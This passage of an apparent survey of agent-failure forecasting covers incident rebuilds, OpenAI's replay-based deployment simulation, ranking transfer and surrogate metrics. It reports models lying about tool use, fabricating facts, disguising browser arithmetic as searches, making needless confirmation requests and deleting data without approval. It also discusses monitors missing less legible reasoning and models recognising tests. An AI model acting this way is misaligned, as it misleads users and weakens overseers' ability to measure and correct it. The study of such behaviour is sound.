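A positive effect shows that the harm depends on the hazard in the rebuilt environment, but the original incident may have had another cause, or several. PocketOS, for example, lost its data because of an agent's decision and several weaknesses in the surrounding systems. If a rebuild included all of these, removing any one weakness would probably prevent the permanent loss, so each could be called "the cause". When a report blames several things, the ROGUE-AI labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision. This makes the labels consistent, but it doesn't show which weakness a company should fix first.

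Incident reports seldom include the agent's instructions, the model version or the conversation before the failure, so builders must fill in these details, and their choices also affect the results. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions, and ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. The harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 runs in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old ones. But the outcomes matched on whether the incident had recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases. With about three runs per version, chance could explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the average over many rebuilt incidents is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

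Some controls were imperfect too. Seven of the replications that reproduced the harm had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard. Five of those seven replications are among the 32 supported results.

Because the incidents are public, they may also appear in the models' training data. Given the opening of each of the 108 replications, three models could name the right incident in only 12. Those 12 reproduced about as often as the rest, so there is little sign that recognizing the incident changed the results. A model might still recognize a replication as a test without identifying the incident it copies.

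The harm rates of 18% to 33% are for agents already facing a hazard, averaged over hazards the researchers selected. To forecast its own failures, a company would also need to know how often its agents encounter each hazard. This is the largest gap for forecasting, and incident reports can't fill it.

A company can avoid some of these problems by rebuilding its own failures, since it has the traces and doesn't have to guess what the agent saw. If the airline's agent changed a booking twice after a timeout, the hazard is that the first change had already gone through. In the control, the agent would get the same timeout message, but the first change would not have gone through, so repeating the request would change the booking only once. The agent might still change the booking twice for some other reason, so the control's failure rate would not be zero by design and would measure how often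 that happens.

The airline would also need more than three runs per version, because it is testing one agent and can't pool results across five models. If an agent changes the booking twice in 20% of such cases, there is a 51% chance that the error won't appear in three runs, and about a 4% chance that it won't appear in 15.

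## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real traffic

Reconstructing an incident shows how an agent behaves when it faces a hazard, but not how often it will face one. A developer whose product is already in use can estimate both from its logs. Last month's requests contain vague instructions, typos and changes of mind about as often as customers produce them. The developer can therefore estimate a new model's failure rate by running it on a random sample of these requests and counting the failures, without listing the conditions or estimating how often each occurs.

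OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

### From old conversations to a forecast

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeping everything that came before each message.
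2. Remove the current model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, count the cases and record the rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If r̂ is the forecast rate for one kind of misbehaviour and r is the rate after release, the error is

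$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\ \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

The error is 1.5 whether the forecast is 20 cases per 100,000 replies and the true figure is 30, or the reverse.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For privacy, they included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, Codex and conversations with attached files. A GPT-5 grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, invented facts and lying about tool use.

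The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced these forecasts. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

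### How good the forecasts were

For disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three changes of model, the real rate of a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). The whole gap comes from five cases in two categories, including three for extremism, where none of the models had failed any challenging prompt, so their scores gave no basis for predicting a direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

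The simulation also forecasts failure rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times greater. Across 60 forecasts, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive than they seem. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others in every model, so repeating the previous model's rates would get most of the order right. For GPT-5.4, the published rates imply a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

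The table shows three categories where the simulation was closer to the outcome than the old rate was, then three where it was further away. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
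| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the old rates on a score that measures how surprising the actual counts are under each forecast, but it didn't (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use that split before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change. When the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5, the old rate was closer in about half of the categories.

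Some of these errors affect old and new models alike, so a comparison between two simulations can be more reliable than a single simulated rate. For example, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6, while the real rate was 56.0. The simulation of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, about 3% lower. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. This correction doesn't help in every category. OpenAI reports its newer forecasts as comparisons of this kind.

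### One error in detail

"Calculator hacking" means that the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 implied 17 cases per million replies, but the actual rate was 352 per million, about 21 times the forecast. This was the largest error in the study.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because the model and the messages are the same, any difference between these replies and the real ones, beyond chance, comes from the simulated environment. Any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated replies to old and new messages comes from changes in what users asked. Multiplying the two factors gives the total error. If the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, no category would have had an error above about 2.5 times, so the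 environment must account for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking.

The researchers suspect the main problem was running the model through different software from the live product, a difference they have since corrected. The method did better at discovering calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies found it, so the same search before release would have revealed it. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

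Later releases have added little evidence about how accurate these forecasts are. OpenAI made similar forecasts for GPT-5.5 by replaying GPT-5.4 conversations, but the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company couldn't fairly check them because it had since changed the simulation too much. A company that wants to check its forecasts therefore has to keep the original measuring procedure.

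### What the comparison implies for stress tests

As in a stress test, OpenAI selected the challenging prompts because they cause trouble, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. To turn the scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, relating three earlier models' scores to their real misbehaviour rates. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, and the line implied 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation had forecast 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

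The simulation beat these estimates in six of nine categories. The difference in average score was not significant for the forecasts made before the release (p = 0.13), but it was significant for the April forecasts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it narrowed the simulation's lead and raised the April p-value to 0.047.

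The challenging prompts, however, have no injected fault and no clean version of the same task, so unlike a perturbation suite, they can't be used to measure how much a particular condition raises the failure rate. A company could combine a perturbation suite's results with exposure figures from its logs. The poor result for challenging prompts is a reason not to treat a score on hard cases as a forecast, but it doesn't show that a timeout test would do equally badly. Testing that would require perturbation scores and field failure rates for the same series of releases.

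### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying an agent is harder because the new agent may need information that nobody recorded. If the airline's old agent searched only for Friday flights and the new one also checks Saturday, the log contains no Saturday result. The airline could let the new agent search the live system, but the agent might then change a real customer's booking.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to write the missing tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, replacing the last part of each run with new work by GPT-5.5. The model that simulated the tools had four aids:

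- the original run, so that it could return the same result when the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

In the realism test, GPT-5.4 saw a real ending and a simulated ending of the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't distinguish the two. Each aid helped on its own. In the later tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated ending 42% and 42.6% of the time, respectively.

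A simulated result can look real and still be wrong. If the simulator invents a plausible Saturday flight at 11:40, the judge may accept it, but the airline can't learn from that run whether the agent would have found a seat. Comparing how often the same model misbehaves in replay and in real use is a better check. For GPT-5.4 in Codex, the two sets of rates were the same within the margin of error.

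Replay also has an advantage over a fault injector because it can reproduce the timeouts and connection failures from the original run at the points where they occurred. These faults keep their natural frequency, timing and duration as long as the new agent makes similar calls. An agent that makes very different calls will miss the recorded faults, and the simulator will have to determine whether its new calls succeed.

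OpenAI has compared one forecast of agent behavior with later use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed internal coding work and predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI says monitoring of the model's later internal use showed increases of similar size, but it doesn't give the rates. Some of the replayed work came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the prediction easier.

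For the next model, the forecast was instead a fall in serious misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor flagged such misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 replayed tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. Some of the fall could therefore be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

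### Whether models take a replay for a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use, or more carelessly if it thinks nothing is at stake. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete conversation and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the original model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and, separately, for any discussion of how it would be graded or overseen.

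| Source of the conversation | Judged to be an evaluation | Explicit statement about an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | Within 2.6 times the real rate |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none found in the others | 0.84% to 76% |

The conventional tests included coding benchmarks, mathematics questions and tests designed to tempt models into misbehaving. The separate copy usually recognised them by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The first column doesn't show that the original model also suspected a test while it worked, because the copy was answering a direct question.

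Replays of long coding tasks are less convincing. In the Astra study, the models' reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replayed runs, 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76% of the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

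Faults can make a model suspect that it is being tested. A reply to a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, says that tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them can trigger this suspicion in both real and simulated use. An agent that wonders whether an injected timeout is a test may therefore be reacting as it would to a real timeout. Testers should compare how often the suspicion arises in each setting before discarding those runs.

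### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

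Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

As a substitute for real traffic, public chat data works worst for predicting the behaviour that matters most for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, singled out six categories linked to agent work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. On one measure, the prediction errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

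Outsiders can still use WildChat to send the same ordinary requests to models from competing companies, which the companies can't do with each other's private data. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies. To do the same for agents, outsiders would need a public collection of long runs with tool results, and someone with private logs would have to check whether the collection predicts real failure rates.

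### Misbehaviour, failure and new uses

None of the 20 categories measures how often tasks fail, and the rates are per reply rather than per task. If the airline's agent books the wrong Friday by mistake and honestly reports the date, the customer has the wrong flight, but the agent may not have committed any of the tracked misbehaviours. An agent can also invent a fact in passing and still complete the booking.

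The airline could replay its own traffic and count wrong bookings instead. With a failure rate of about 4%, 2,000 replayed tasks would give a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The airline would need a grader that can work out which booking the customer wanted, and its mistakes could go unnoticed. If the grader misses half of the wrong bookings both in replay and after release, the forecast will match the measured failure rate, but both figures will be half the true rate.

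Replaying one reply or one stretch of work also leaves out the customer's reaction to it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting misbehaviour in chat. Simulating several turns might help more with a booking that depends on three clarifying questions, although the simulated customer would introduce errors of its own.

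Like any random sample, a replay will usually miss rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and considers targeted tests necessary for rarer failures.

Past traffic also can't include requests that users haven't yet thought to make. In the ChatGPT data, the typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations. But even last week's conversations won't show what customers will ask for once the airline lets its agent issue refunds for the first time.

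## Checking whether rankings and improvements carry over

Some decisions don't require a forecast of the failure rate. An airline choosing between five agents only needs to know which will fail least often, and engineers changing an agent only need to know whether the change will reduce failures. A perturbation suite could answer both questions even if its estimates of the failure rates were badly wrong.

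### How well an order carries over

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. For n agents without ties, where d_i is the difference between agent i's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite, and it averages zero when they are unrelated. In an invented example, two airlines use the same laboratory results to choose among the same five agents.

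| Agent | Laboratory failures | Failures at the first airline | Failures at the second airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| B | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| C | 18% | 4% | 8% |
| D | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| E | 26% | 7% | 9% |

At each airline, four agents are one place away from their laboratory rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Both airlines pick A, which ranked first in the laboratory. A is the best agent at the first airline, but at the second it fails 200 more times than B in every 10,000 tasks. Anyone who reports a rank correlation should therefore also report how much worse the top laboratory agent did than the best agent available. With only five agents, a random ordering would also reach a ρ of 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

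### The competition evidence

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel and colleagues) argues that rankings often fail to transfer, and cites the two correlations mentioned earlier, 0.69 and −0.13. Both correlations come from a 2025 competition to build agents for industrial maintenance. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered, but only 20 entries on the planning track and 13 on the execution track reached the final comparison. Every entry used the same model, LLaMA-3-70B. Teams could rewrite the planning prompt on the planning track and the code that carries out the plan on the execution track. The organizers scored each entry on 11 public tasks, and later on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar kinds of equipment.

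For planning, the correlation of 0.69 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.87, so the two orders did agree to some extent. For execution, the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether the two orders agree.

With 11 tasks, each task is worth nine points. If an entry had a 55% chance of completing any given task, luck alone would typically change its score by about two tasks between the phases. The leader on the public execution tasks fell by three tasks and two other teams rose by two, so these reversals may be largely due to luck. The organizers also carried forward each team's best public submission, which favours entries that had been lucky. This may explain part of the 11-point fall in the average planning score, though the hidden tasks may also have been harder. The final order also depended on how the organizers combined the scores. The official winner came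 first in only 44% of 80 alternative weightings.

Hidden test tasks still differ from deployment because the same organizers wrote them and ran them in the same controlled environment. A correlation of 0.95 would have shown that results on the public tasks predict results on similar tasks, but not how often the agents would fail in a factory.

Rankings have carried over better in other studies. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) predicted rankings on eight benchmarks from subsets of their tasks, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. The method still predicted the order when the agents used a different harness, although the share of variation in scores it explained fell from 90% to 65%. *AgentVQA* (2026) compared 12 models on fixed visual questions and in an interactive environment. The rankings correlated at 0.895 for the most similar category of questions, and less for the others.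 Strong and weak models are easier to rank than 13 variations on one model, and a company choosing between versions of its own agent often faces the harder comparison.

*AgentPerturb* allows a more direct check on perturbation tests because it tested the same ten models on both office tasks and software tasks. The models' rankings by the share of their clean score lost under perturbation are almost unrelated across the two kinds of task, with a correlation of about 0.05 calculated from the published figures. But a company cares more about how many tasks an agent completes under disturbance than about how much of its score it loses. The next table, also calculated from *AgentPerturb*, shows how well three other scores predict the ranking on perturbed software tasks.

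| Score used as the predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Perturbed office tasks | 0.58 |
| Clean office tasks | 0.44 |
| Clean software tasks | 0.98 |

With ten models, the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The value in the third row is much higher, partly because the clean and perturbed runs share the same 25 software tasks. Even so, an ordinary test on the same tasks predicted the models' order far better than a perturbation test on different tasks.

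### Proposed tests of transfer

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three ways to check whether a ranking transfers. The mildest splits a benchmark at random and compares the agents' rankings on the two parts. A harder one ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and checks whether the ranking holds on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest perturbs the tasks by rewording requests, renaming equipment, shifting time expressions and adding irrelevant details. One example replaces "last week" with "two weeks ago to one week ago", which may refer to different days, so a changed answer wouldn't always be a mistake.

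The paper would count its position as supported only if the correlation fell below 0.85 on at least two of the three checks and some other conditions were met. Short, noisy tests could produce correlations that low even if the agents' true order never changed, so the checks need many tasks. The paper plans a pilot and would weaken its claim if the correlation on the random split exceeded 0.95.

Patel and colleagues haven't yet run the experiment. All their evidence comes from industrial maintenance, and they have no data linking rankings to results such as how often operators override a deployed agent. Their third check also treats perturbed tasks as the standard for judging a clean ranking, so it can't show whether the perturbed tasks predict performance in deployment.

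### Why a good ranking can mislead about a change

Suppose three agents complete 60%, 75% and 90% of an airline's timeout trials, and fail 8%, 6% and 4% of its real tasks. The laboratory scores rank them correctly. Engineers then tell the best agent to retry more readily, and its laboratory score rises to 95%. If the pattern across the three agents held, its real failure rate would fall to about 3.3%. But some retries change a booking twice, and the failure rate rises to 5%.

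Medical researchers know this problem well. A biomarker can correlate with survival across patients, and yet a drug that improves the biomarker may not help patients live longer. They call a measurement that stands in for the outcome a surrogate. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the idea to AI products. For each past change i, τ_S,i is its true effect on the laboratory score and τ_Y,i is its true effect on the outcome in real use. The strength of the surrogate is

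$$R^2 = \text{Corr}(\tau_S, \tau_Y)^2$$

calculated across changes of the same kind. Nobody observes the true effects, only noisy estimates of them, and noise weakens the apparent relationship:

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \kappa_S\,\kappa_Y\,R^2$$

Each κ is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between changes. If κ is 0.8 in the laboratory and 0.5 in real use, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise, then estimates the chance that a new change will fail to help.

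In a worked example with an R² of 0.6 and a 10% limit on that chance, a company could, without a live test, release any change that raised the laboratory score by at least 2.94 points and drop any that lowered it by at least 3.02 points. Even with this fairly strong surrogate, about 80% of changes fall in between and still need an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version.

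The method also needs a long history of changes with both laboratory and live results. In simulations with a 5% limit and 100 past changes, one history in five led to a rule that exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, 6% of histories did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 3%, the airline would need about 5,300 tasks per version, or roughly a month of its traffic. At one change a month, collecting 200 changes would take almost 17 years.

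Past changes must also be comparable with the next one. Suppose model upgrades usually improve both the laboratory score and the real outcome, while prompt edits usually worsen both. Pooling them can give an R² of 0.81, as in one of Schultzberg's examples, even if laboratory effects don't predict which of two prompt edits will do better. A biased grader can also reverse the sign of a single result. In another example, a real gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 because the grader is three points less likely to recognize correct answers from the new version.

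Schultzberg's only real data come from 183 A/B tests that measured clicks on headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The corrected R² was 0.023, and under the rule, every headline went to an A/B test. A clear headline isn't necessarily appealing, so the weak result isn't surprising, and it provides no evidence either way about perturbation suites.

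### The closest studies so far

No published study appears to have used a perturbation suite to forecast the failures of several versions of an agent, then deployed those versions to check the forecasts. The closest study used ordinary tests, rather than perturbation tests, of Meta's conversational assistant. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would return within six hours, and used it to score replies from candidate versions. They combined this score in a formula with three other facts about each candidate, including whether its model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current one. They froze the formula before the A/B tests they used to check it.

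In the first five tests, 22 comparisons were between models from different tiers. The raw score gave the wrong direction in all 22, while the combined formula gave the right one. Results were similar in the next eight tests.

| Comparison | Predictor | Clear predictions | Correct | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | Raw score | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Different tiers (35) | Combined formula | 33 | 33 | 0 |
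| Same tier (78) | Raw score | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Same tier (78) | Combined formula | 42 | 25 | 0 |

In the remaining cases, the A/B test found no clear effect. Most of the improvement seems to come from the tier label. In the first five tests, a version of the formula that used only the label predicted almost every clear effect, although it used the full formula's margins of error. Within a tier, where most prompt and harness changes fall, the formula may have added nothing to the raw score. The tests also measured engagement rather than failure, and although the predictions were made before the tests, the researchers chose their analysis afterwards.

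Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared 11 deployed versions of an agent that helps customers of Nubank, a digital bank, find out where their card is. Versions that failed fewer of the bank's offline checks had more satisfied customers. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient. Later versions also had more tools and better instructions, so the correlation may reflect general progress rather than the checks' ability to predict the effect of the next change. The bank had already used the checks to screen out unpromising versions, so nobody knows how many of the rejected versions would have satisfied customers.

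Offline improvements matched gains in satisfaction less closely for the bank's other agents. Satisfaction with its debt-management agent rose by 40 points while offline failures fell by only 3.5. For its credit-limit agent, two kinds of offline failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by just 4.5. Each agent had its own checks, so the failure reductions aren't directly comparable across agents.

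*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) comes closer to checking artificial faults against real ones, but it tests a monitor rather than an agent. The researchers validated the monitor with sabotage and set the success criteria before observing it in live use. The monitor had caught none of four held-out failures offline, and it found no real failures during a quiet period of live use. Some studies use "validation" to mean something else. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), it refers to 10,000 turns of deliberately difficult tests with a 42% defect rate, which the paper warns against treating as a production rate.

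### Designing a validation study

The airline could run the missing study on its own agent. It would learn the most by comparing versions with similar clean scores but very different perturbed scores, like those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the office tasks in *AgentPerturb*. If the suite measures something that matters at the airline, Pro should fail less often there, even though Flash has the higher clean score.

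The study also has to include some versions that did badly on the suite, because otherwise the airline can't find out whether any of them would have worked well in deployment. It can limit the risk by giving all versions only tasks whose results staff can easily undo. Pan and colleagues found teams that allow agents only to read data, or that check the agents' changes in a sandbox. Such limits have to be the same for every version, or a weak agent with strict limits may look reliable.

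Before deployment, the airline writes down how it expects the agent versions to rank and how much it expects each to change failures compared with the current agent. It makes one set of predictions from the perturbation tests and another from clean-task accuracy, and adds a third forecast in which nothing changes. It also decides what counts as a failure. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, added a final check to agents in a simulated shop. The check blocked 61% of wrong results but also 17% of correct ones, so whether it reduced failures depends on whether a blocked correct result counts as a failure.

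The rival forecasts need as much care as the suite's own. When Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, they entered one of the old failure rates as 74 instead of 267.7, which made their own method look better until they corrected it. Registering the data and code with the forecasts makes such mistakes easier to find.

All versions should then run at the same time, with customers assigned to them at random. *CARE* (2026) describes this setup for customer-service agents, with customer satisfaction as the main measure. The airline would also have people label a random sample of tasks without knowing which version handled them. Nubank starts each new version on 1% of its traffic. At the airline, 1% would be 100 tasks a month, with about four failures, so each version needs a much larger share.

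Recording exposure reduces the number of tasks needed to compare versions. Suppose a change is meant to reduce failures on vague instructions from 10% to 7%. Tasks with vague instructions make up a fifth of the airline's total, so the overall failure rate would fall only from 3.98% to 3.38%, and detecting that takes about 15,500 tasks per version. If the airline compares only the tasks that began with a vague instruction, it needs about 1,350 of them per version, which it would get from about 6,800 tasks. The customer writes the first message before the agent does anything, so the agent can't affect which tasks belong in this group. Rate limits are harder to use this way, because an agent that makes more calls will run into more of them. The airline should still count failures on the other tasks, in case the change does harm there.

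The last step is to check whether the suite adds anything to clean-task accuracy. If P is the perturbed score, C the clean score and Y the success rate in real use, the partial correlation is

$$r_{PY\cdot C} = \frac{r_{PY} - r_{PC}\,r_{CY}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PC}^2)(1-r_{CY}^2)}}$$

Suppose perturbed scores correlate with real success at 0.80, clean scores at 0.75, and the two scores with each other at 0.90. The partial correlation between perturbed scores and real success, controlling for clean scores, is then 0.43. The airline would need about 40 versions for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from zero, which is more than most companies will run side by side. Companies could pool results if they used the same test suite and definition of failure. A single company is better off testing a few changes in detail and recording exposure.

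If the forecasts prove good and the airline starts releasing changes based on the suite's results alone, it would stop collecting the live comparisons that could reveal when the forecasts go wrong. Schultzberg proposes still sending a random share of those changes to A/B tests.
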